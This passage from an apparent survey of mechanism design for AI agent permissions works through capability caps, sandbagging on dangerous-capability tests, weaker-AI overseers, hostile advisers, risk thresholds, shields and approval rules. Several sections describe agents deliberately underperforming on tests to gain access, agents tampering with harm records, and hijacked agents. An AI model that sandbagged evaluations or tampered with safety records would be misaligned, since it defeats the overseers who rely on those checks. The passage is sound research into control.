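The following values of W, worked out from the same formulas, show how much is at stake in this example:

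| Rule | W |
|---|---|
| No cap | −0.0396 |
| Ideal caps, with every agent free to underperform | −0.0372 |
| Best common cap | −0.0371 |
| Ideal caps, with capability known | −0.0370 |

The common cap achieves about 97% of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. Sandbagging makes the test useless here but does little harm, because the ideal caps for the agents it affects differ by less than 0.1. In the two-agent example, the ideal caps were $600 and $900, and the common cap achieved a much smaller share of the possible improvement.

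The paper's example of a mixed case has a bias of 0.08 at both ends of the range and 0.48 in the middle. With capability again uniform, the best rule gives every agent with a capability between about 0.57 and 0.84 a cap of 0.57. Above that range the caps rise, reaching 0.92 for the strongest agent. An agent in the middle can't get the looser caps because it can't pass the harder tests. The proposition covers only rules that set a cap, and Bergemann and colleagues note that other permitted sets would sometimes do slightly better.

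Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards before they release a model that tests as more dangerous. If a higher score on these tests leads to less access, a model that values access has a reason to underperform. The policies may still be right, since a model that could help someone build a weapon might do far more harm than anything in these examples. But they depend on tests that a model can't fail on purpose. One technique adds a little random noise to a model, which can reveal abilities it was hiding. Bergemann and colleagues also cite evidence that hidden capabilities tend to persist despite countermeasures.

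### Average bias and uncertainty about bias

Suppose next that every agent is able to take any action, and the principal is unsure only about the bias. Let b̄ be the average of the biases the agent might have, and σ² their variance. If the agent has full discretion, it always misses the principal's ideal action by b, so

W = −(b̄² + σ²)

A principal who gives full discretion should therefore be willing to trade squared average bias (b̄²) against variance (σ²) one for one. In the paper, a lower b̄ means better average alignment, and a lower σ² means better "interpretability" because the principal can predict the bias more accurately.

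With restrictions, the best cap is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

provided that none of the possible biases is negative or larger than this cap. The principal can't do better by offering a menu of permitted sets. An agent with a larger bias wants a looser cap, while the principal wants to give it a tighter one. Since any agent can claim any bias, it would simply ask for the set it prefers.

The cap treats squared average bias and variance as interchangeable, but the principal's expected utility does not:

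| Agent's bias | W with no cap | Best cap | W with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0400 | 0.80 | −0.0293 |
| 0.05 or 0.35, equally likely | −0.0625 | 0.75 | −0.0378 |
| 0.4 | −0.1600 | 0.60 | −0.0747 |
| 0.25 or 0.55, equally likely | −0.1825 | 0.57 | −0.0699 |

Uncertainty about the agent's bias makes the principal worse off when the average bias is 0.2, but better off when it is 0.4 and there is a cap. In the second case, the cap limits the damage if the bias turns out to be 0.55, while an agent with a bias of 0.25 uses its discretion much better than one with a bias of 0.4. More generally, if the possible biases are spread symmetrically around their average, b̄, a small increase in variance helps the principal whenever the best cap is below 2b̄.

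This result compares different agents, and it doesn't mean that the principal benefits from knowing less about a given agent. In the last row, a principal who learned the bias would cap the action at 0.75 if the bias was 0.25 and fix the action at 0.5 if the bias was 0.55, which would raise W from −0.0699 to −0.0625.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the best cap, better average alignment always raises the value of reducing variance. In the table, replacing an uncertain bias with its average raises W by 0.0084 when the average is 0.2 and lowers it by 0.0048 when the average is 0.4. Under full discretion, the value of reducing variance doesn't depend on the average.

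Permissions can therefore affect which training method a developer should prefer. In one of the paper's examples, more intensive training lowers the average bias but makes the result less predictable. A developer who planned to give the agent full discretion would stop at an average bias of about 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap in place, the developer should train further, to an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap removes much of the danger from the extra uncertainty.

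### A weaker AI system as overseer

A principal may be unable to judge a strong agent but have a weaker AI system that can, for example by reading the agent's written reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues consider an overseer that learns the agent's bias b but doesn't know which action is right. The overseer has a bias of its own, w, which the principal knows. The principal can give the overseer one of three powers:

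- It can allow the agent to act freely or block it, in which case the action is fixed at ½.
- It can choose any permitted set for the agent.
- It can set the agent's rewards for each action.

Each power includes the ones listed before it, so the overseer always prefers the last, control over rewards. With it, the overseer can make the agent do exactly what the overseer wants, which is to exceed the right action by w. The principal's W is then −w², no matter how biased the agent is.

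The principal's preference depends on both biases. Suppose the overseer has a bias of 0.1 and the agent has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. W is then:

| Chance that the agent is biased | Allow or block | Choose a permitted set | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.0045 | −0.0057 | −0.0100 |
| 10% | −0.0090 | −0.0087 | −0.0100 |
| 20% | −0.0180 | −0.0148 | −0.0100 |

An overseer that can only allow or block makes no difference here. It would allow the agent to act in both cases, because even the biased agent's choice is closer to the overseer's wishes than a fixed action would be. An overseer that chooses permitted sets gives the biased agent a cap of 0.9, where the principal would have chosen 0.7. It also imposes a floor of 0.2, which makes the unbiased agent's choices worse. In the advertising example, this floor would force a well-behaved agent to spend at least $200 on every job. When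 the agent is unlikely to be biased, the harm exceeds the benefit.

The more biased the overseer, the less power it should have. If the agent has a 5% chance of being biased, the overseer should set rewards when its own bias, w, is 0.05, choose permitted sets when w is 0.07, and only allow or block when w is 0.1.

In theory the principal can do better by limiting which rewards the overseer may choose. The paper constructs a list of reward schedules, one to exactly cancel each bias the agent might have. Each schedule also permits two extreme actions. If the overseer picks the wrong schedule to get its own way, the agent sometimes takes an extreme action, and the overseer loses more from that than it gains. The overseer therefore picks the right schedule, and the agent does exactly what the principal wants. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

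The construction is fragile because an honest mistake has the same effect as a dishonest choice. If the overseer's bias can be as large as 0.1, the extreme actions must lie beyond about 1.56 and −0.56, although the right action is always between 0 and 1. If the overseer misjudges the agent's bias by 0.05 in either direction, the agent takes an extreme action 5% of the time and W is about −0.019. With errors of the same size, average W would be higher, at −0.0125, under an overseer with a bias of 0.1 and free control of rewards. A principal who needs to rule out extreme actions could not use the scheme.

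### An agent that may be hostile

A cap based on average bias is little help if the agent may be trying to cause as much harm as possible. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an AI system that either fully shares the principal's goals or is fully hostile. Their example is a risky medical treatment, which is worth 1 for a patient who needs it and −1 for one who doesn't. The principal knows that 30% of patients need it but not which ones, so would treat nobody without help. The AI system receives another attribute of each patient and reports how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The principal can check only that the report is consistent with the known 30%.

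Suppose the attribute separates 10% of the patients from the rest. The AI system can persuade the principal to treat those 10%, but not the other 90%. The principal would treat the larger group only if at least half of it, or 45% of all patients, needed treatment. The result per patient is therefore between −0.1 and 0.1. With an attribute that separates 30% of the patients, it is between −0.3 and 0.3. The principal can limit the loss without understanding how the AI system reasons, by limiting the share of cases it can influence.

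For a principal who maximises expected utility, an intermediate limit has no advantage in this example. Let x be the share of patients exposed, up to 30%, and h the probability that the AI system is hostile. If the attribute turns out to be as useful as possible to whichever kind of AI system receives it,

W = (1 − h)x − hx = x(1 − 2h)

This is highest at 30% exposure if h is below ½ and at zero exposure if h is above ½. Exposing only 10% makes sense for a principal who can't accept a loss greater than 0.1 or isn't willing to estimate h.

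Partial exposure can be best when the principal's own information is less decisive. If 40% of patients need treatment, an attribute that splits them 40 to 60 allows a hostile AI system to claim that two thirds of the larger group need it. The principal then treats 60% of all patients, and in the worst case none of them needed it. The outcome is 0.4 if the system is aligned and −0.6 if it is hostile. Separating just under 20% prevents this and changes the outcomes to about 0.2 and −0.2. The principal should choose the wider exposure if the probability h that the system is hostile is below one third, the narrower one if h is between one third and one half, and no exposure if h is higher.

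The revised *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) adds a limit on how many patients in each group receive treatment, and the AI system chooses only which ones. If the share is fixed at 40% in the last example, the worst outcome improves from −0.6 to −0.4 while the best stays at 0.4. A company could similarly fix the share of refund claims that an agent may approve. Counting approvals is easier than checking whether each one was right. As a principal becomes willing to accept more risk, the paper recommends relying on the AI system first in groups where about half the patients need treatment, and later in groups where it is clearer whether to treat.

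The threshold of one half depends on the choice being this simple. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser that tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. With only two possible states of the world, the adviser can be useless unless it is truthful more than half the time. With many states, the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of states.

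For example, suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten modules, and an adviser that knows where it is names one. If the adviser is truthful 15% of the time and otherwise names a wrong module, the named module has a 15% chance of containing the bug, compared with 10% for a guess. The principal should follow the advice, as long as a wrong choice wastes only the time spent looking. An agent with permission to rewrite the module could do much more damage, so the low threshold applies to taking its advice, not to giving it write access.

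### Several abilities, changing preferences and broken promises

The results on caps assume that a single number describes an agent's ability and that actions can be placed on a single scale from smaller to larger. But a real agent may be better than its predecessor at writing code and worse at negotiating, and patching tests and deleting them differ in kind, not just in amount. The general framework in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* doesn't require abilities or actions to be ordered this way. If the lists of types and actions are finite, a computer can efficiently check whether agents would follow a given plan honestly, although finding the best plan is harder.

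The rule that passing a test should only ever add permissions also applies here. Under this rule, an agent that chooses correctly by its own standards can't gain by failing on purpose, because extra options never leave it worse off. The rule may be too restrictive when the tests reveal a dangerous ability. To keep a tool from agents that could misuse it, a principal must then also withhold it from weaker agents, or find a test that the more capable agents can't deliberately fail.

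The results also assume that b is a stable property of the agent and that the agent knows its value. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. A principal could treat this variation as uncertainty about b. If half of the prompts produce a bias of 0.05 and the other half 0.35, the earlier table gives a cap of 0.75. But this works only if the prompts in use resemble those in the tests. An attacker who plants an instruction chooses the agent's bias after seeing the cap, so an average over past prompts won't predict it.

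Finally, the principal must keep to the announced rule. This is easy when bias falls with capability, because the rule gives each agent the cap that the principal would want after seeing its score. When bias rises with capability, the principal has a reason to break the rule. In the example with a common cap of 0.75, an agent has nothing to lose under the rule by showing that its capability is 1, but once it has, the principal would like to lower its cap to 0.70. An agent that expects this will underperform, even though the announced rule gives it no reason to. A company that publishes a permissions policy can usually amend it. The best rule for using advice in *Robust Trust* doesn't have this weakness, because it is also the principal's best response to a particular strategy of the hostile adviser.

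Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the analysis to agents that expect their test results to affect later deployment. In one example, underperforming has a cost for the agent that grows with the square of the shortfall, and a higher score reduces its chance of deployment. Its best shortfall is

shortfall = δ × B × ω × ν

where B is how much the agent values deployment, δ is its discount factor for the future, ω is the probability that the principal uses the score, and ν is the reduction in the chance of deployment for each point scored. If δ × B is 1 and ν is 0.2, the agent scores 0.2 below its ability when the principal always uses the score, and 0.1 below when the principal uses it half the time. A principal who knew all four numbers could add the shortfall back, unless the agent had already reduced its score to zero. But B describes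 the agent's preferences, which the principal was trying to find out.

Tian also gives a reason to extend an agent's autonomy in stages. In another example, the principal restricts the agent partly because of what the agent privately knows at the start. This part of the restriction shrinks by a constant factor each period as that knowledge becomes less relevant. If the factor is one half, an eighth remains by the fourth period. The agent's total autonomy need not rise steadily, because its abilities and incentives may also change. The example assumes that the principal can make payments the agent cares about and can commit to the whole schedule in advance.

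## Hard limits, penalties and risk thresholds

The advertising agent's cap applies to the amount spent, which a payment system can check. Principals also want rules about what an action might cause, such as "don't lose the customers' data". An agent can rarely be sure whether an action will cause such a loss, so the rule has to specify how much risk is acceptable and whether a large enough benefit can justify more risk.

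### One choice under several rules

Suppose a shop's agent can do one of four things to the shop's database tonight. The agent shares the shop's goals and its estimates are right, so its choice depends only on the rule it follows.

| Action | Gain | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate the whole database | $1,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | $500 |
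| Migrate one table | $100 | 0.05% | $50,000 | $25 | $75 |
| Rebuild the backup system | $200 | 0.05% | $1,000,000 | $500 | −$300 |
| Only write a plan | $20 | 0 | none | $0 | $20 |

If the agent subtracts the expected loss as a penalty, it migrates the whole database. A rule against any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harm forbids that, and the best remaining action is to migrate one table. If safety has absolute priority, the agent only writes a plan, because every other action carries some risk. If the shop's permitted set D contains only writing plans and migrating single tables, the agent migrates one table and needs no risk estimate.

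The 0.1% threshold costs the shop $425 here. It also doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so it permits the agent to rebuild the backup system. An agent that weighed expected losses would decline, but one rewarded only for gains would go ahead. A principal can reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold where the harm would be worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of agents into four tiers that could be used to set these thresholds, from easily checked work such as drafting up to work that can do irreversible harm, such as healthcare.

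The case for a threshold is that estimates are often wrong. The full migration is not worthwhile if the true chance of a loss is above 2%, so an agent that follows the penalty rule will make a bad choice if it underestimates the risk by a little more than half. With the threshold, it would have to underestimate the risk tenfold to go ahead with the migration. An agent might also exaggerate the gain, by mistake or because someone has hijacked it, but this doesn't affect whether an action meets the threshold.

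### A budget for expected losses

The principal can also let the agent maximise gains while keeping the expected loss within a budget. For an agent that acts repeatedly, researchers write this as a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which each action affects the next state and the agent has to respect limits on total cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ uₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ B

Here uₜ is the utility gained at step t, cₜ is the cost, B is the budget, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the budget with a price η on each unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier or shadow price:

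maximise E[Σ γᵗ (uₜ − ηcₜ)]

Suppose the budget in the database example is an expected loss of $100 a night. The best policy is to migrate the whole database on 16% of nights and one table on the others, which gives an average gain of $242. The corresponding penalty is $1.89 per dollar of expected loss, because at that rate the two actions are equally attractive. At $1.80, the agent would migrate the whole database every night, with an expected loss of five times the budget. At $2.00, it would migrate just one table every night. A penalty can therefore replace a budget, but the principal should still check what the agent does under it.

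A budget of this kind limits only the average cost. On the nights when the agent migrates the whole database, the chance of losing $50,000 is still 1%. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ at 0.99, a budget of 10 allows a cost of 0.1 at every step forever, which adds up to an undiscounted total of 100 over the first 1,000 steps.

### Authorisation as a filter

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, combine several of these rules. Their survey covers agents that offer help nobody has asked for, so at each moment the agent can stay silent, ask, assist (for example with a draft) or act. The agent first narrows its actions to a permitted set:

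D = {a : a is authorised, and P(loss from a > H) ≤ ε}

H is the level at which a loss counts as severe, and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Within D, the agent maximises a utility that adds the benefit to the task and the user's long-term benefit, and subtracts for interruptions, questions, errors and lost privacy. Some of the subtracted items can also have budgets of the kind just described.

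Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a filter because they hold that no benefit should make up for its absence. A ledger records which actions the user has authorised, on what, for what purpose and until when. It changes only when the system verifies that the user has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. Suppose a user has accepted ten suggested calendar changes, and the agent is 99% sure that the user would also want it to cancel a meeting. If cancelling is worth 5 and the penalty for acting against the user's wishes is 100, the expected penalty is only 1, so a penalty rule lets the agent cancel. The filter blocks the cancellation because the ledger contains no permission to cancel meetings, though the agent may still be able to ask for it.

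The system's design affects the penalties that remain in the utility. An undo function makes errors less harmful, and processing data on the user's own device reduces the loss of privacy. The survey also recommends separate permissions for reading, drafting, reversible changes, outside communication and irreversible commitments. All this is still a proposal, and none of the 13 benchmarks and studies in the survey's main comparison tracks long-term outcomes for individual users.

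The limit ε on the probability of a severe loss applies to each step separately. If ε is 0.1%, an agent that keeps every action just within it can still be very likely to cause a severe loss over a year, and the framework doesn't limit this total risk. Philosophers have argued about a closely related problem for two decades.

### Absolute priority when nothing is certain

Some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, such as punishing someone for a crime they didn't commit. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) asks what such a theory requires when nobody can be sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another.

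Suppose an agent must never delete data that somebody needs. If any chance of a violation is enough to forbid an action, the agent can delete nothing, because there is always some chance that somebody needs the file. Treating a violation as an infinite loss has the same result, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of it makes the expected loss infinite. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it will almost never apply. The remaining option is to set a threshold and forbid deletion when the chance that somebody needs the file is above, say, 10%.

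Jackson and Smith's objection to thresholds uses two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot its skier. Suppose a moral theory requires you to shoot a deliberate killer but absolutely forbids shooting someone who doesn't know about the danger, and you can't tell which kind either skier is. If the theory forbids shooting only when the chance of innocence is above 10%, and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, you should shoot each of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 17%, so you must not shoot both.

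This problem doesn't affect every hard limit. Huemer notes that a defender of absolute priority could avoid it if we could be certain whether the forbidden condition holds, but doubts that this works for any widely held moral theory. It does work for many permissions, because software can check before each operation whether an access token covers a repository. A principal can therefore forbid all unauthorised access without forbidding everything else, which is a good reason to treat authorisation as a filter. The problem still applies in full to hard limits on harm, because we can't be certain whether an authorised action will do harm.

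### Small risks that add up

The problem is more serious for AI agents because they take far more actions than most people do. Small risks add up, as they do with repeated use of a quantilizer. If 1,000 independent actions each just meet a 0.1% threshold, the chance of at least one harm is 63%. The principal could keep the total below 1% by cutting the threshold to 0.001% per action, but a cumulative budget is more flexible. The agent starts with 1%, and each action uses up its own estimated chance of harm until nothing is left. The total chance can't exceed the budget even if the risks are related, because the chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the events' separate chances.

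An agent's choice of jobs can depend on whether its budget limits the chance of harm or the expected loss. With a budget of 1% for the chance of any harm, the shop's agent could gain $1,000 by migrating the whole database once, or $2,000 by migrating 20 single tables. It would gain the most, $4,000, from 20 jobs like rebuilding the backup system, each with a 0.05% chance of losing $1 million. If the budget limits expected loss instead, the agent chooses single tables, which gain $4 per dollar of expected loss, compared with $2 for the full migration and $0.40 for the backup job.

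Huemer uses criminal trials to raise two difficulties for cumulative limits. First, if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%, they could still punish about 100 innocent people over a million convictions, and a limit on the total risk of punishing anyone innocent would forbid the whole system. Second, it is unclear whose risks to add together. If each jury has its own 5% limit, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%.

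Both difficulties also arise with agents. A risk limit that suits one agent may be impossible for a company running 10,000 of them to meet, but if each agent has its own limit, the company can take more risk just by starting more agents. The principal who would bear the losses should therefore have a single risk budget that the agents share.

The principal may not need a cumulative limit if losses add up and the risk estimates are good. Suppose each of the 1,000 actions gains $100 and has a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000. On average, each action is worth $50 and the series is worth $50,000, even with a 63% chance of at least one loss. A cumulative limit makes sense for a principal who couldn't survive a loss, or who suspects that the agent's risk estimates are all too low for the same reason.

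### Attempts to rescue the threshold

*Moral Absolutism Defended* (Hawley 2008) proposed eliminating every option whose chance of a violation is above the threshold, then choosing among the rest. In the case of the two skiers, you would eliminate shooting both and shoot one. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) shows that the first step can eliminate every option. A doctor must treat 30 patients, each with a 90% chance of responding to Drug A. Any patient who doesn't respond to Drug A will be harmed by it and needs Drug B. Giving everyone Drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, which exceeds even a 95% threshold. Another absolute rule forbids giving any patient the drug more likely to harm them, which excludes Drug B. The doctor therefore has no permitted option, although giving everyone Drug A is plainly best.

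An agent's permitted set also removes options before the agent compares them, so it needs an action that is always available. Tang and colleagues always count silence as authorised, but silence can still fail their risk test, for example when an agent has noticed a fire. They do not consider cases where the agent is required to raise an alarm.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, apply the threshold to the risk each person faces instead of to the total risk. Neither skier faces more than a 9% risk of being shot while innocent, so you may shoot both. However, as Lee-Stronach points out, several small risks to the same person still add up. Huemer's case, which uses a 10% threshold, is more troubling. A soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at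 random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. Under a similar rule, an agent would be allowed to publish the records of a tenth of a company's customers, as long as it picked them at random.

*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) tries to explain where a risk threshold might come from. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house on the day of a big game. If keeping a promise has infinite value and breaking one has infinite disvalue, helping dominates going to the game once the chance that you promised reaches 50%. Tarsney accepts that 50% seems far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person,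 and presents it as a minimum requirement that leaves room for stricter principles. The argument therefore gives a principal no reason to set the threshold at 0.1% rather than 1%.

Tarsney deals with the skiers by assessing each choice separately, never the combination. This gives an odd result if one bullet could hit both skiers. You may fire it if you could also have shot them separately, but not if the single shot is your only way to shoot either. By the same reasoning, whether an agent may delete 1,000 files with one command would depend on whether it could have deleted them one at a time.

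Huemer's solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is certain to happen counts for a finite amount L, a violation with probability p counts for p × L, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This is the penalty rule, which avoids the paradoxes and is the best rule for a principal who knows p and L. But the agent choosing the action often estimates p itself, and it may be mistaken or hijacked. The methods that follow therefore have a separate system judge the risk.

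### Computing the safe actions in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a component called a shield to an agent that learns by trial and error. The shield can list the safe actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Its designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. A rule might require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing some action three times in a row.

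The designers also need a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to make the agent break the rule. Software starts with the states that satisfy the rule and removes any state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could force it out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. If K is the set of remaining states, the permitted actions in state s are

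D(s) = {a : every possible next state after a is in K}

Suppose an agent manages an account that must never be overdrawn. The account receives $100 a day and pays bills of up to $100 a day. The agent can also book a server for three days at $200 a day, with no option to cancel. In the worst case the bills use up all the income, so the booking takes $600 from the balance. The shield permits the booking only when the account holds at least $600. A check covering only the next day would permit it at $200, and the account could be overdrawn on the second day. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

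The guarantee holds however the agent learns or reasons, but only if the model covers everything the environment can do. If real bills can reach $150, the account may still be overdrawn. If the designers cautiously assume bills of up to $200, the balance could fall by $100 every day, so no starting balance is safe forever and K is empty. A shield allows no risk within its model, but it can still permit useful actions because the model excludes some events, which the designers have to choose.

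A shield also differs from least privilege in that it permits every action that could not lead to a violation of the safety rule, while least privilege permits only the actions the job requires. An agent should usually have both, since the account shield would not stop the agent from emailing the account details to a stranger.

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) uses a model with probabilities, so the requirement can be a limit on risk or on the average of a quantity such as the number of moves. The method produces a set of allowed actions for each state, and the requirement must hold whichever allowed actions the agent takes and whatever the environment does. The designer sets a penalty for withholding each action, and the software looks for the sets with the lowest total penalty. In the paper's example, a robot must reach its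 destination in at most five moves on average, although another robot may get in its way. The software can let it start by going south, which takes 3.5 moves on average, or east, which takes 5.

Permissions at different steps can depend on each other. Suppose a software release has two stages, each with a fast method that has a 0.6% chance of causing an outage, and the total chance must not exceed 1%. Allowing both fast methods gives 1.2%, so the designer has to withhold one. If the penalty is 5 for withholding the first and 2 for withholding the second, the designer withholds the second. Dräger and colleagues prove that randomly choosing which actions to allow can lower the expected penalty. In this example, the designer could always allow the first fast method and allow the second two-thirds of the time, which brings the total to 1%. If the model records whether the agent used the first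 fast method, the designer can more simply allow the second only when the agent didn't use the first, treating the risk limit as a cumulative budget.

Finding the best sets is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem, though the software can stop early with a usable answer. The larger obstacle for a general-purpose agent is that the model must cover everything that might happen, and nobody can list that for an agent that browses the web or runs commands on a company's servers. Shields are more practical for narrow rules about things software can track, such as balances, the number of messages sent, or whether tests ran before a release.

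### Bounding the risk when the model is uncertain

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the single model with many theories about the world. Each theory predicts the chance that an action will cause harm, and has a probability that is updated as data come in. Averaging these predictions can be dangerous if the true theory is one of a minority that predict harm, so the paper bases its bounds on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

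Suppose an agent wants to delete a database table, and there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the table | 70% | 0.1% |
| Another service reads it | 25% | 2% |
| It holds the only copy of some records | 5% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 3.1%. Proposition 3.3 applies when the data are independent draws from an unchanging source. Its bound is the chance of harm under the theory with the highest product of probability and chance of harm. Here that is the third theory, so the bound is 50%. With enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than a bound chosen this way, but the proposition gives no figure for how much data is enough.

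An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so its data are rarely of that kind. Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.1, it drops the third theory and the bound is 2%. With α at 0.03, it keeps the third theory and the bound is 50%. The bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

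α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

If the three theories started out equally likely, an α of 0.1 gives a guarantee of just under 70%, and an α of 0.03 gives about 91%. In this case, the looser setting of 0.1 is less cautious than taking the average.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple game. An agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, and the game explodes if the reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee would need α below 0.00005, but the guardrail blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0. It rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values worked about as well as the plain average.

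They also gave one guardrail the true chance of harm for every option. With a threshold of 10% per step, explosions were still frequent. A game can last 25 steps, and a 10% risk at each step adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. So a per-step threshold can allow a high total risk even when the risk of each step is known exactly.

The bounds hold only if the true theory is among those considered, and computing the probabilities exactly is impractical for realistic sets of theories. The paper also leaves open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. For instance, an agent might tamper with the records of harm. Until the recording fails, the theory that harm occurred and the theory that someone recorded harm make identical predictions, so data can't separate them. If α is low enough to keep both theories, and the true one counts tampering as harm, the guardrail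 can block the first attempt.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn to the system that would estimate the risk. They propose a predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happens after anyone uses its predictions. Training should then give it no reason to understate a risk in order to bring about some outcome. The predictor can serve as a guardrail, which blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system did nothing. (The odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

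Because the guardrail compares each action with inaction, it doesn't block an action for risks that exist anyway. But log-odds measure relative changes. An action that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in 10 million increases the log-odds by 4.6, while one that raises it from 5% to 10% increases them by only 0.75. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first action, which adds almost no risk, and allow the second, which adds 5 percentage points. A principal using this measure would probably also want to limit the absolute increase in risk.

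The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper argues that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which rarely happens by chance and isn't rewarded in training. The theorem depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and the paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign that another service reads the table, an honest predictor may put the risk of deleting it at 0.1%, and the guardrail will let the agent delete it.

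## When the agent should have to ask first

A guardrail can underestimate a risk, so the principal might also require the agent to get someone's approval before a step such as deleting a database table. This is a third option besides allowing or forbidding the action, and a short calculation shows when it is the best one.

### Allow, ask or forbid

Suppose an action is good with probability p, in which case the principal gains B, and otherwise does harm H. Asking costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. The reviewer approves every good action, but also approves a fraction q of the bad ones. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier sections.) The three choices are worth:

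Allow: W = pB − (1 − p)H

Ask: W = pB − (1 − p)qH − c

Forbid: W = 0

Asking is better than allowing if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

(1 − p)(1 − q)H > c

It is better than forbidding if

pB − (1 − p)qH > c

Let p = 0.99, B = 1, H = 200 and c = 0.2. Allowing the action is worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79. If the reviewer approves 90% of bad actions, asking is worth 0.99 − 1.8 − 0.2 = −1.01, the same as allowing the action. In that case, the principal should forbid the action, which is worth 0.

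Unlike a fixed threshold on the chance of harm, these conditions also take account of the size of the harm and the quality of the reviewer. With the other values unchanged, the best choice for each H is:

| Share of bad actions approved, q | Allow if H is | Ask if H is | Forbid if H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 20 | above 20 | never |
| 0.11 | below 22 | 22 to 718 | above 718 |
| 0.4 | below 33 | 33 to 198 | above 198 |
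| 0.8 or more | below 99 | never | above 99 |

A principal with a perfect reviewer never has to forbid this action. With a fallible reviewer, asking is best only for a middle range of harms, and the principal should forbid the action if the harm is greater. This range disappears when q reaches 1 − c/(pB), which is about 80% here. Beyond that point, the principal should either allow the action or forbid it.

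An undo function lowers H, so it can remove the need for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests considering reversibility when deciding permissions, so that two actions of the same type can be treated differently.

### Acting, asking or waiting

The calculation goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

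Horvitz compared the expected utilities of the three choices and derived two threshold probabilities. The program waits below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. With a perfect reviewer and an H of 200, the thresholds are 20% and 99.9%. If H is only 2, as it might be for a calendar window that the user can close, the upper threshold falls to 90%.

The utilities could change with the situation. An unwanted action bothers people more when they are concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer after a long message, because users wanted to read the message first. Users could set the utilities themselves or just choose the two thresholds.

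Horvitz considered one decision at a time, but in a long task an early mistake can spoil all the steps after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out when an agent should stop for a check. At each check the user confirms the latest result. If it is wrong, the user looks back for the first mistake and corrects it, and the agent redoes the later steps. Checking more often means more time spent confirming results, but fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake. The method works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

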